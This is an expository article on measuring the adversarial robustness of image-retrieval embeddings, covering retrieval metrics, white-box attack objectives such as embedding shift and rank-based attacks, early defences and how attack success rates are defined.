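# Evaluating the robustness of image-retrieval embeddings: attack success, embedding shift and retrieval metrics

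## What does robustness mean for an image-retrieval embedding?

Image retrieval means finding the pictures in a stored collection that best match a given picture. Online shops use it to find a product from a photograph. Robots use it to work out where they are by matching the camera's view against pictures with known locations. Current systems mostly rely on embeddings. A neural network turns each image into a vector of about a hundred to more than ten thousand numbers, and the system returns the stored images whose vectors lie nearest.

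An image-retrieval embedding is robust, roughly, if small deliberate changes to an image do not spoil the search results. To measure this, an evaluator first has to specify how large the changes may be, who makes them and with what knowledge, which collection the system searches, and what counts as a spoiled result. Ordinary models can do very badly on such a test. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked two place-recognition models built on DINOv2, a large pretrained image network from Meta. On unmodified images, the models ranked a correct picture first for 69% to 94% of queries, depending on the model and the benchmark. After an attack that changed each pixel value by at most one level on the 0-to-255 scale, they did so for at most 0.2%.

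### From a photograph to a ranked list

Suppose a shopper photographs a lamp and wants to buy one like it. The home-goods retailer Wayfair lets shoppers submit such a picture through its main search bar, according to *From Pixels to Purchase* (2026). The photograph is the query. The shop's product pictures are the gallery (some papers call them candidates), and the shop has computed their embeddings in advance.

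*Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a working image-retrieval pipeline. When a seller lists an item, an image encoder from Google's SigLIP family, followed by a compression step, turns the picture into an embedding of 128 numbers, which the pipeline stores with the item's identifier. A search finds the stored embeddings nearest to the query's embedding and returns a list of the matching items. The query here is the picture of the item the user is viewing, but a phone photograph could go through the same steps. The shop then drops items with very different prices and reorders the rest by category. Robustness studies generally leave out this filtering and reordering and score the raw list. That is partly reasonable, because later steps can't recover an item missing from the list. In *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026),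 nyris, a company that builds product-identification systems, calls the ranking engine the most critical component of its own system.

A gallery image that correctly answers the query is a positive, and every other gallery image is a negative. The benchmark's builders decide what counts as correct. For the lamp, a positive would be another picture of the same product. For place recognition, Kira and colleagues count a picture as positive if it was taken within 25 metres of the query's true position.

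The most common score is recall at K, or R@K, the share of queries with at least one positive among the K nearest gallery images. In *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding*, Song, Xiang and colleagues (2015) use each test image in turn as a query against the rest of the test set, and count images of the same class as positives. The name can be misleading because "recall" elsewhere in information retrieval means the share of all correct items that a search finds, whereas R@K requires only one. Clean R@1 is the score at K = 1 on unmodified images, and attacked R@1 is the same score after a stated attack.

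Mean average precision (mAP) covers more of the ranked list than R@1. For each positive in a query's list, it takes the share of images up to and including that one that are positives. The query's score is the sum of these shares divided by its total number of positives, and mAP is the mean score over all queries. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) uses a version that counts only the first R places, where R is the query's number of positives. If a query has ten positives and only two appear in the first ten places, at places 1 and 10, its score in this version is (1/1 + 2/10) / 10, or 12%. A list with positives in all ten places scores 100%, although R@1 is perfect for both lists.

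### Distance and cosine similarity

"Nearest" needs a yardstick, and systems differ in which they use. Kira and colleagues rank by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. *Visual Search Augmented Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Attribute Value Extraction from Product Videos* (2026) ranks product images by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the embeddings have length one, as they usually do in this field, the choice does not affect the ranking. For any two vectors a and b,

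‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b.

With both lengths equal to one, the first two terms add up to 2 and the product a·b is the cosine, so

squared distance = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity.

A higher cosine therefore always means a smaller distance. If the lamp photograph has cosine 0.9 with one gallery image and 0.8 with another, the squared distances are 0.2 and 0.4, so the distances are about 0.45 and 0.63. The first image ranks higher by either measure. Distances run from 0, for identical embeddings, to 2, for opposite ones.

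For unit-length embeddings, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank shifts in the same order, but equal changes in cosine don't produce equal changes in distance. A fall in cosine from 1.00 to 0.98 increases the distance from 0 to 0.20, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.48 adds only about 0.02. Comparing how far two attacks moved an embedding therefore requires both figures to be in the same measure.

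### The attacker and the budget

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, give the commercial motives for these attacks. A seller could alter a product image in the gallery to raise its ranking or lower a competitor's, and someone intercepting traffic between the shopper and the server could alter the query. Kira and colleagues allow only changes to the query, arguing that a place-recognition database is built offline and is read-only, so their results don't cover attacks on the gallery.

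Both papers use white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients. The gradients show whether to increase or decrease each pixel value to raise or lower a chosen quantity. In the place-recognition study, the attacker also has the embeddings of the clean gallery. Few real attackers know this much. Zhou and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that attacks without such knowledge are much harder to carry out, so a model that withstands a white-box attack should withstand those too.

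The budget, written epsilon, caps the change to any single pixel value. At 8/255, an attacker may move each value by up to eight levels in either direction. Such a change is hard to see, but the attacker can alter every value at once, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values.

The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack for image classifiers. Its update rule is

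xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, L is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel value, up or down, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which returns any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest allowed one. (An attacker who wants to lower L subtracts the step instead.)

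With a budget of eight levels and steps of one level, a pixel value that starts at 120 reaches 128 after eight steps if its gradient stays positive. A ninth step would raise it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128. The attack recomputes the gradient at every step because the other pixel values are changing too, which may reverse the gradient's sign at this pixel and lower its value again. Zhou and colleagues use 32 steps of one level at this budget.

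PGD finds a harmful change, but not necessarily the most harmful one. Attacked R@1 is therefore an upper bound on the model's worst-case R@1 on the same queries, and a stronger attack could lower that bound.

### How retrieval differs from classification

Much of the thinking about robustness still comes from work on classifiers, such as that of Mądry and colleagues. A classifier produces a score for each class, so the attacker has an obvious choice of loss L, one that rises as the correct class's score falls. An embedding has no class scores. The attacker also cannot use the rank of the right answer directly, because a rank is a whole number. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the rank unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Zhou and colleagues instead compare distances, which change smoothly as the pixels change. Many such comparisons are possible, and each gives a different attack.

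A classifier's answer depends on one image, whereas a retrieval system's answer also depends on the gallery. Suppose the lamp photograph lies 0.50 from its nearest positive and 0.80 from its nearest negative. The gap, which is the distance to the nearest negative minus the distance to the nearest positive, is 0.30, and the search succeeds. If the shop then adds a rival lamp whose embedding lies 0.45 from the photograph, the gap becomes −0.05 and the search fails, even though the photograph and the network are unchanged. For the same reason, an attack that does no harm in a sparse gallery can succeed in a crowded one. An attacked R@1 therefore describes a model together with its gallery, and the test galleries of Kira and colleagues range from 607 to 36,558 images.

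A retrieval network also has to handle classes that were absent from training, since shops add products all the time without retraining it for each one. Musgrave and colleagues explain that embeddings suit this situation because a system can match a query to its neighbours even when the query's class is new. Benchmarks often reproduce this by using half of the classes for training and the other half for testing. A defence therefore has to protect images from classes it was not trained on.

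### The benchmarks and five early defences

Three benchmarks with such a split are common in this literature: CUB (photographs of birds, sorted by species), CARS (car models) and Stanford Online Products, or SOP, which Song and colleagues assembled from eBay listings. The table lists the test half of each split.

| Benchmark | Test images | Test classes | Positives per query, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
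| CUB | 5,924 | 100 | 58 |
| CARS | 8,131 | 98 | 82 |
| SOP | 60,502 | 11,316 | 4 |

The last column follows from the other two and affects how scores should be interpreted. A bird query has dozens of positives that could rank first, while a product query has only about four, among ten times as many images.

Two other benchmarks are simpler: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey pictures of clothing. Each has images of 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes, which are the same in training and testing. Zhou and colleagues attack these two with budgets of up to 77/255, nearly a third of the full brightness range, but use at most 8/255 on the other three. Results from the two groups are therefore not directly comparable.

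The defences tested on these benchmarks all use adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Retrieval networks usually train on triplets, each made up of an anchor that serves as the query, a positive and a negative. The triplet loss is max(0, m + d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative)), where d is distance and m is a margin, often 0.2. The loss is zero when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least m. When Zhou and colleagues attacked triplets in the way that works for classifiers, training collapsed and all the embeddings crowded together.

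Five defences are designed to avoid this problem. EST (Embedding-Shifted Triplet), from *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020), trains on images whose embeddings an attack has moved as far as it can from the originals. SES (Suppress the Embedding Shift) trains on clean triplets and adds a penalty for the largest embedding shift an attack can cause. ACT (Anti-Collapse Triplet) uses an attack to pull the positive and the negative together and trains the network to separate them. HM (Hardness Manipulation), from Zhou and Patel's *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (2022), attacks each triplet only until the anchor's distance to the positive, minus its distance to the negative, reaches a set level. CA-TRIDE, from Tian, Lin and colleagues' *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* (2023), alternates between attacking anchors and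 attacking the other two images, and stops the attack when a running measure indicates a risk of collapse.

The published tables for these defences date from 2021 to 2024 and describe small networks, with four layers for the digits and clothing and ResNet-18, an 18-layer design from 2015, for the rest. We can't use them to predict how a 2026 model would perform, but they are still useful for studying the metrics because they report many different measurements on the same trained models. They also hint at how much unseen classes matter. With EST, clean R@1 fell from 99.0% to 98.3% on MNIST and from 53.9% to 8.5% on CUB. Zhou and colleagues connect the larger drop with the unseen classes. This is plausible, but CUB also has harder images and the CUB model used a different network, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each of the three contributed.

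### Three kinds of measurement

An evaluator can measure the effect of an attack on the lamp photograph in three ways. Attack success is whether the attacker got the intended result, such as a particular rival lamp in first place. Embedding shift is the distance between the photograph's embeddings before and after the attack. Retrieval metrics measure how the shopper's list of results changed, for example whether a positive still comes first or how many of the original ten nearest products are still in the list.

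## Which white-box attacks should the evaluation run?

An evaluation should cover each image an attacker could plausibly change and each result they could want from changing it. One attack is rarely enough, because each attack maximizes or minimizes a single objective, and a model can hold up well against one objective and fail badly against another at the same budget. For a claim about attacked R@1, a sensible minimum is two attacks, one that compares the nearest positive with the nearest negative and one that moves the query's embedding as far as it can.

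### Changing the query or changing the gallery

A query-side attack alters the image someone searches with, so it affects only that search. A gallery-side attack alters a stored image, which can affect every later search, but the attacker has to guess what people will search for. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes an extreme version of the gallery-side attack in which an adversary, without needing to control any queries, adds or modifies one item so that it ranks near the top for as many queries as possible, either on one topic or on virtually any topic.

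Whether an attacker controls the query or a gallery image depends on the application. A seller who uploads a product picture to a shop controls a gallery image. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, study a content filter that gives each new image the label of its nearest neighbour in a labelled pool. Someone trying to get an unsafe image past this filter controls the query.

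The table lists the attacks this section defines. "Gallery" means the attacker needs embeddings of stored images, and "labels" means the attacker needs to know which of those images are positives.

| Attack | Image changed | Goal | Gallery? | Labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding shift (ES) | Query | Move the embedding as far as possible | No | No |
| Targeted mismatch (TMA) | Query | Imitate the embedding of a chosen image | No | No |
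| CA+, CA− | One gallery image | Raise or lower its rank for chosen queries | Yes | No |
| QA+, QA− | Query | Raise or lower the rank of chosen gallery images | Yes | No |
| Learning-To-Misrank (LTM) | Query | Put negatives ahead of positives | Yes | Yes |
| Greedy Top-1 Misranking (GTM) | Query | Approach the nearest negative | Yes | Yes |
| Greedy Top-1 Translocation (GTT) | Query | Push the first result down the list | Yes | No |
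| Rank score | Query | Bring a negative closer than every positive | Yes | Yes |

An evaluator working on a benchmark already has the gallery and the labels, so they can run the attacks in all eight rows. The last two columns matter when judging how much a real attacker would need to know.

### Attacks that need only the model

In the formulas below, q is the clean query, q̃ is the attacked query, f gives an image's embedding, and d is the distance between two embeddings. Every attack must also stay within its budget.

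The embedding-shift attack has the simplest objective:

ES: maximise d(q̃, q).

Croce and colleagues attack CLIP (trained on image-caption pairs) and DINO (trained on images alone) by maximising the squared distance, which is largest at the same point as the distance itself. Their attacker is someone who wants to stop a service from finding images similar to their own. ES has to start from a slightly randomised copy of the image, because at the clean image the squared distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD would never move.

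ES does not account for where the embedding ends up. It may move the lamp photograph's embedding into a region full of toaster images, or into an empty region where the nearest image is still of the correct lamp.

Targeted mismatch gives the movement a destination. With t as the target image,

TMA: minimise 1 − f(q̃)·f(t),

where the product is the cosine similarity. The attack comes from Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, who had a benign use in mind. A user wants to know whether a private photo appears in a search engine's index, but doesn't want to hand it over. The user takes an unrelated picture, such as a flower, and alters it until its embedding matches that of the private photo. The search engine receives a flower and returns the results for the photo.

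Tolias and colleagues add a distortion penalty to the objective instead of capping the change to each pixel value. The penalty is λ‖x − x_c‖², where x is the altered picture, x_c is the original flower and λ is the penalty's weight. Zhou and colleagues replace the penalty with a fixed budget and choose the target at random. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) limits how many values the attacker may edit in a targeted attack on CLIP and DINOv3. A few hundred edits change well under 1% of the values in a 224 by 224 colour image. Success rates under these three limits aren't comparable, even where the objective is nearly the same.

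If q̃ reached the target's embedding exactly, the two result lists would be identical. An attack that stops short may change the results much less. Suppose it raises the photograph's cosine similarity with a rival lamp from 0.30 to 0.80, while the similarity with the correct lamp is still 0.85. The embedding has moved a long way towards the target, but the correct lamp still ranks first. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026), which describes an attack on remote-sensing retrieval, adds a separate ranking term to its objective for this reason.

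Neither ES nor TMA uses the gallery, but an attack can work well without it. To attack the content filter, Croce and colleagues took 16 images of the class they wanted to imitate, none from the filter's pool, and moved the query towards all 16 at once. At 8/255, the share of unsafe images that an ordinary CLIP model recognised as unsafe fell from 91.6% to 4.2%. This task was fairly easy, though, because the query only had to land near any one of the 500 safe images in the pool. Reaching one particular product in a large shop would be harder.

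An evaluator should compute gradients through the same image-resizing code that the system uses, as well as through the network. Tolias and colleagues found that different implementations of the same resizing method gave different embeddings, and that this could change the outcome of an attack, because the pattern an attack adds to an image tends to consist of fine detail.

### Replacing the rank with inequalities

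A seller who wants a product on the first page cares about its rank. For a query q and a gallery image c, the rank is

Rank(q, c) = 1 + the number of gallery images x with d(q, x) < d(q, c).

The rank is a count to which each gallery image adds either 0 or 1. Each image's contribution switches abruptly between these values, so the rank gives the attacker no gradient to follow.

Zhou and colleagues keep the comparisons but measure by how much each one fails. Their Candidate Attack changes c into c̃ to raise its rank for a set of queries Q in a gallery X:

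CA+: minimise Σ over q in Q, Σ over x in X, of max(0, d(q, c̃) − d(q, x)).

Each term is a triplet loss without the margin. It is zero if c̃ is closer to the query than x is, and otherwise it equals the difference between their distances. For example, if the changed image is at distance 0.70 from the query and three other images are at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, the changed image ranks third and its loss is 0.30 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.40. If the attack brings it to 0.65, it still ranks third, but the loss falls to 0.25 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.30, so the loss can provide a useful gradient even when the rank doesn't change.

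To lower an image's rank, the attack reverses each comparison:

CA−: minimise Σ over q in Q, Σ over x in X, of max(0, d(q, x) − d(q, c̃)).

The Query Attack is the mirror image. The attacker changes the query to move a set C of stored images up or down:

QA+: minimise Σ over c in C, Σ over x in X, of max(0, d(q̃, c) − d(q̃, x)),

and QA− again swaps the two distances.

These sums are a stand-in for the rank, and they can disagree with it. An image that trails two rivals by 0.01 each has a loss of 0.02 and ranks third. An image that trails one rival by 0.30 has a loss of 0.30 and ranks second. The attack prefers the first position, although the second is better for the seller. One alternative is a soft rank, which replaces each abrupt switch with a smooth one:

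soft rank = 1 + Σ over x of σ( (d(q, c) − d(q, x)) / τ ),

where σ is the sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, and τ sets how sharp the step is. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) uses a version based on similarity scores to attack text retrieval, and Kira and colleagues use the distance version, with τ = 0.05, to train their defence. At that setting, the two rivals in the example give soft ranks of about 2.10 and 2.00 (counting only the rivals ahead), so the order is now right. The price is a weak gradient for distant rivals. The rival that is 0.30 ahead exerts only about 1% of the pull of one that is level, so an attack that starts far down the list may hardly move.

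Attack success depends heavily on how many queries or images the attacker tries to influence. Zhou and colleagues measure the outcome as a rank percentile, where 0% is the top of the ranked gallery. They start CA+ from randomly chosen pairs, which average about 50%. On an undefended MNIST model at 77/255, CA+ brought the image to 3.3% with one query but only to 15.9% with ten, because an image can't be close to two queries that are far from each other. CA− hardly weakened, reaching 69.9% with one query and 69.1% with ten, because its queries were drawn from the images most similar to the attacked one. Their robustness evaluation uses one query, the easiest case for the attacker. That is the right choice for a stress test, but it provides little evidence of how easily someone could create a hub that appears in everyone's results.

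An attacker may also want to avoid suspicion. If QA+ lifts one product in a lamp search but fills the other results with unrelated products, the shopper will notice. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a variant with an extra term that keeps the five best original results near the top. In the MNIST test, the plain attack lifted a random image's rank from about 50% to 3.7%, while the variant lifted it only to 29.2%. Zhou and colleagues leave the extra term out of their robustness evaluation to give the attacker the easier task.

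### Attacks on the first result

R@1 fails exactly when the nearest negative is closer to the query than the nearest positive. The remaining four attacks all target the top of the ranked list, but only one has this condition as its objective.

Learning-To-Misrank comes from person re-identification, the task of matching pedestrians across cameras. In *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) reduced the accuracy of one leading system from 91.8% to 1.4%. They trained a second network to produce the noise and combined the misranking objective with several others, including one that keeps the noise hard to see. Zhou and colleagues keep only the central idea and run it with PGD:

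LTM: minimise max(0, distance from q̃ to its farthest negative − distance from q̃ to its nearest positive).

The LTM objective reaches zero only when every negative is closer than every positive, which is far more than an attacker needs. Suppose the lamp photograph lies 0.50 from its nearest positive, 0.80 from its nearest negative and 1.40 from its farthest negative. To spoil the search, the attacker has to close the 0.30 gap between the nearest positive and the nearest negative. LTM pushes the positive away, but it also pulls in the negative at 1.40, which is unlikely to become the top result.

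Greedy Top-1 Misranking picks the most promising wrong answer and heads for it:

GTM: minimise d(q̃, n*), where n* is the negative nearest to the clean query.

The attack fixes n* at the start and does not use the positives. If a positive lies in the same direction as n*, it also gets closer to the query and may still rank above n*.

Greedy Top-1 Translocation (GTT) is QA− applied to whichever image currently comes first. Zhou and colleagues derived it from QAIR, a black-box attack that tries to replace the whole top of the list, and they check whether the original first image is still among the first four. GTT needs no labels, so it measures whether the list is stable, and an unstable list can still be correct. With the ACT defence on MNIST, the original image stayed in the first four after only 1.1% of the attacks, while R@1 under GTM was 96.1%. MNIST has about a thousand test images of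 each digit, so one correct image can easily displace another.

Kira and colleagues use an objective that follows the R@1 condition closely. Their rank score is

s(q̃) = m + distance from q̃ to its nearest positive − distance from q̃ to its nearest negative,

and the attack maximises it. The margin m is 0.1, and the search for the nearest negative covers only the five that were nearest to the clean query. The lamp photograph starts at 0.1 + 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.20. A negative overtakes every positive once the score exceeds 0.1. Unlike GTM, the attack can switch to another of the five negatives on the way, and it also pushes the nearest positive away. Because a sixth negative could still end up in front, the authors judge success by ranking the full gallery and not by the score.

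Kira and colleagues maximise s itself, which always has a slope, rather than max(0, s), the form this kind of loss usually takes in training. For the lamp photograph, and for any other query whose gap exceeds 0.1, max(0, s) is zero and so is its gradient. An attack on max(0, s) would therefore leave the most secure queries untouched, and the model would look robust. The same cut-off at zero is harmless in CA+, QA+ and LTM, because those attacks minimise their losses and reach zero only once they have succeeded.

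### How the objective changes the result

Zhou and colleagues ran ES, LTM and GTM on the same small MNIST networks from 2021, with the same budget of 77/255. The table gives R@1 in per cent.

| Model | Clean | Under ES | Under LTM | Under GTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.0 | 0.6 | 21.7 | 10.5 |
| EST | 98.3 | 78.4 | 58.6 | 31.6 |
| ACT | 98.6 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 96.1 |

For the EST model, about a fifth of the queries fail under one objective and more than two thirds under another, so someone who ran only ES would report a fairly robust model. Each figure is an upper bound on worst-case performance, which makes the lowest, 31.6%, the most informative. The true worst case may be lower because some queries that survive GTM may fail under ES.

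The order of the attacks also reverses, with ES doing the most damage to the undefended model and the least to the EST model. This is probably because EST trains on images produced by the ES attack, so the network learns to limit how far an embedding can move. The direction of the move hardly matters when an attacker can move an embedding almost anywhere, but when only a short move is possible, an attack that moves the embedding directly toward a wrong answer is more effective.

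On Fashion-MNIST, how the two defences compare depends on the attack. The EST and ACT models scored almost the same under ES, at 57.2% and 58.5%, but under GTM they scored 17.6% and 68.0%. ES is a poor test of a defence trained against ES, and the same caution applies to any defence tested with its own training attack.

GTM is not always the strongest attack. On the undefended CUB, CARS and SOP models at 8/255, ES and LTM reduced R@1 to zero, while GTM left it at 14.1%, 13.4% and 6.3%, respectively. Using labels doesn't guarantee a stronger attack either, since on the undefended MNIST model ES did more damage than both attacks that use them. An evaluator can't tell in advance which objective will do the most damage, and running several takes little compute compared with training the model.

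### Can simple white-box attacks stand in for the rest?

The eight attacks don't cover adversaries who can't see the model's weights, or universal perturbations, where a single pattern of changes works on any image. Zhou and colleagues leave both out of their robustness evaluation, arguing that a model that resists the easier white-box attack will probably resist these harder ones too.

A universal or black-box attack that stays within the budget can't do more harm than the most harmful change the budget allows, because a white-box attacker could have made the same change to each image. But an evaluator knows only the change that PGD found, which may be less harmful. If the worst change for each image would make 95% of queries fail and PGD makes 40% fail, a black-box attack could still make 70% fail. PGD's result therefore limits what the other attacks can do only if PGD comes close to the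 most harmful change and the attacks have the same objective. The EST model's 78.4% under ES did not predict its result under GTM, although both were white-box attacks with the same budget.

A result from Zhou and colleagues shows that an attack can fall far short of its optimum. They used the discreet version of QA− on an undefended CARS model to push a top-ranked image down the list. The image fell to a rank percentile of 10.0% at 2/255 but only to 3.8% at 8/255, and the results the attack was meant to preserve held their places equally well in both cases. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the second attack missed a better solution. Zhou and colleagues explain that larger changes trigger the penalty for disturbing the other results, and the optimiser then works on restoring them. This variant isn't part of their robustness evaluation, but the plain attacks use the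 same optimiser.

Direct comparisons mostly favour the argument. Croce and colleagues tested their robust models with Square Attack, a black-box method that uses random search instead of gradients, and it found no weaknesses beyond those the white-box attacks had found. Their task was to decide which of two images looks more like a third, which is similar to retrieval from a gallery of two. *SentAttack* (2026) compares two versions of one attack on text search, one that uses the target model directly and one that uses a substitute model trained on the target's results. On a collection of documents, the success rate for reaching the first ten results was 38.8% with the target model and 35.2% with the substitute, and for the first hundred it was 77.1% and 74.3%. The white-box version was stronger, as the argument predicts, but only by about three points. Hiding the weights therefore protected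 the system very little, and the white-box figure was a good estimate of the danger from outsiders.

The gap can be much larger when the attack leaves out a whole component. The detector that screened the LAION image collection for unsafe content consists of a CLIP model followed by a small classifier. It still caught 28.2% of the unsafe images when Croce and colleagues attacked it through the CLIP embedding alone, but none when they included the classifier in the attack. An evaluator who wants the white-box result to cover weaker attackers too has to attack the complete system.

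The argument is weakest for defended models, because a defence can distort the gradients without removing the weakness (gradient masking). A black-box attack that doesn't use gradients may succeed where PGD fails. Kira and colleagues tested one of their defended models for gradient masking, using more steps, random restarts and larger budgets, and found no sign of it. But they ran no gradient-free or transfer attacks on the defended models, and every attack in their evaluation maximises the same rank score. Adding ES and GTM would test whether the robustness extends to other objectives, and adding a random-search attack would test whether it is only an effect of distorted gradients.

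## What counts as a successful attack?

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Retrieval papers define both in several ways, so the same attacked images can produce very different rates. For a claim about R@1, the clearest choice is to attack only queries whose first result is correct and count a success when that result becomes wrong. The rate then equals the relative drop in R@1, so readers can check it against R@1 before and after the attack.

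### Five definitions of success

Suppose the shop's gallery has three correct pictures of the lamp, L1, L2 and L3. Before the attack, the first four results are L1, L2 and two other products. After the attack, they are L3, L2, a rival lamp and a toaster, and L1 is ninth. The attacked photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the rival lamp. Whether this attack succeeded depends on the definition of success.

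| Success means | Labels needed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No positive is in first place | Yes | Failure |
| The original first image leaves the top four | No | Success |
| The old and new top-four lists share nothing | No | Failure |
| The rival lamp reaches the top three | No | Success |
| Similarity to the rival lamp exceeds 0.80 | No | Failure |

The right definition depends on how someone uses the results. Kira and colleagues use the first, which suits a robot that acts on its best match. The second is the criterion for the GTT attack, which pushes the first result down the list. Zhou and colleagues check the top four places because keeping the image in first place would be even harder for the model.

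Li, Li and colleagues (2021) use the third definition in *QAIR*, with lists of 16 images. One of their examples is a system that protects graphic designs by checking whether a copy appears among the nearest results. To evade it, an attacker must remove the protected design from the whole list, not just from first place.

The success rate also depends on K, the number of top results considered. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked models that match images with captions, and counted a success when an originally correct match fell out of the top K. In one test of image search by caption, their attack succeeded 60.2% of the time at K = 1 and 33.3% at K = 10. Their tables label these success rates R@1 and R@10, so a high R@1 there indicates a strong attack, the opposite of its usual meaning.

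### Reaching a chosen rank

A seller who wants a product on the first page of results needs it to rank at or above a certain position, but Zhou and colleagues report the average rank percentile after the attack. On their undefended SOP model, CA+ raised randomly chosen images to an average of 0.1%, which they describe as almost reaching the top. In a gallery of 60,502 images, that is about 60th place.

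That average could result from very different outcomes. If 90 of 100 attacked images reach first place and the other ten land at 600th, the average is about 61st, the same as if all 100 land at 61st. A shopper who looks at 20 results would see the product in 90% of searches in the first case and never in the second. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) reports something close to the second case. Two simple ways of altering a product's picture raised the product by thousands of places on average, but almost never got it into the top results.

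A success rate with a stated cut-off avoids this ambiguity. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) uses first place as the cut-off and reports that one altered image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. The unaltered image that ranked first most often did so for only 102. Each attempt here is a query, so the result shows how widely a single altered image is retrieved, but not how often the attack would work on other images.

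The target's starting rank also matters. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), a study of text-based recommenders, separates Success@k, which requires the target to reach the top k, from Promote@k, which also requires it to have started outside the top k. The two would be nearly identical for randomly chosen images in a large gallery, because few would start in the top k. They could differ a lot for a lamp seller who attacks only lamp searches, where the seller's lamp may already rank second.

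### Passing a similarity threshold

Face-recognition systems often decide whether two photographs show the same person by comparing their similarity with a threshold, and many attack studies use the same test. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) counts an impersonation as successful when the cosine similarity with the target person exceeds a preset threshold. The attack succeeded 54% of the time against a ResNet50 network and 27% against FaceNet. Yet average similarity to the target rose less on ResNet50, from 66% to 77%, than on FaceNet, from 18% to 48%. The attack probably succeeded more often on ResNet50 because even randomly paired faces had an average similarity of 68% on that network, so a smaller increase was enough to pass the threshold.

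A threshold has to suit the model and the way the system prepares its images. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examines four thresholds that face-privacy papers have copied from one another since 2021. They are supposed to accept 1% of pairs showing different people, but they accept 2.3% to 5.4% when the evaluation uses whole photographs instead of aligned face crops. A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier, because the attacker needs a similarity above it, and makes dodging recognition look harder, because that requires a similarity below it. Correcting the thresholds more than halved two published impersonation results.

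Success rates also become uninformative near 0% and 100%. Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same attacked photographs with and without face alignment. The success rates differed by 2.7 percentage points at a budget of 8/255, by 22.2 at 16/255 and by 5.2 at 32/255, while the difference in cosine similarity stayed between 0.028 and 0.037. Almost every attack failed at the smallest budget and almost every attack succeeded at the largest, so the rates could not differ much at either. The same can happen with any yes-or-no criterion, including whether the first retrieved result is wrong.

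### Which queries count as attempts?

Measures with the same name can have different denominators. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) defines a classifier's fooling rate as the share of all images whose label changes, whether or not the first label was right. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of radar target recognition, defines it as the share of correctly classified images that become misclassified. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through models' audio input, also counts only initially correct cases, so that the model's ordinary errors don't inflate the rate.

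For retrieval, the second kind of denominator connects the success rate to R@1. Suppose a benchmark has N queries, of which C have a correct first result before the attack. The attack makes B of these wrong, and it makes G of the initially wrong queries correct by accident. Then

clean R@1 = C / N,

attacked R@1 = (C − B + G) / N,

relative drop = (clean R@1 − attacked R@1) / clean R@1 = (B − G) / C.

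The success rate among initially correct queries is B / C. If the evaluator attacks only those queries, the others remain wrong, so G is zero and the success rate equals the relative drop. For example, if 60 of 100 queries start out correct and the attack makes 45 of them fail, R@1 falls from 60% to 15%, and the relative drop and the success rate are both 75%.

Now suppose the evaluator counts every query with a wrong first result as a success. The success rate rises to 85%, because it now includes the 40 queries that were already wrong as well as the 45 that the attack spoiled. This rate equals 100% minus attacked R@1. An attack that changed nothing would score 40%. The distortion is worst for inaccurate models. The EST-trained CUB model has a clean R@1 of 8.5%, so an attack that changed nothing would score 91.5% against it.

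Accidental corrections have the opposite effect. If the attack in the example also changes the 40 wrong queries and six of them become correct, attacked R@1 is 21% and the relative drop is 65%, while the success rate among initially correct queries is still 75%. *Facial Attributes* (2018) showed that imperceptible changes can correct a classifier's mistakes, but those changes were deliberate, and accidental corrections are presumably rarer. They are most plausible with an attack such as ES, which ignores the gallery and could move a badly placed query next to a positive. The attack of Kira and colleagues keeps the step with the highest rank score, so a query that starts out wrong should rarely end up right.

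When clean accuracy is low, the relative drop can be well below the success rate even if few wrong queries become correct by accident. If 2% of the EST-trained CUB model's wrong queries became correct, the gap would be about 21 points. For the undefended MNIST model, which has a clean R@1 of 99.0%, it could be at most one point.

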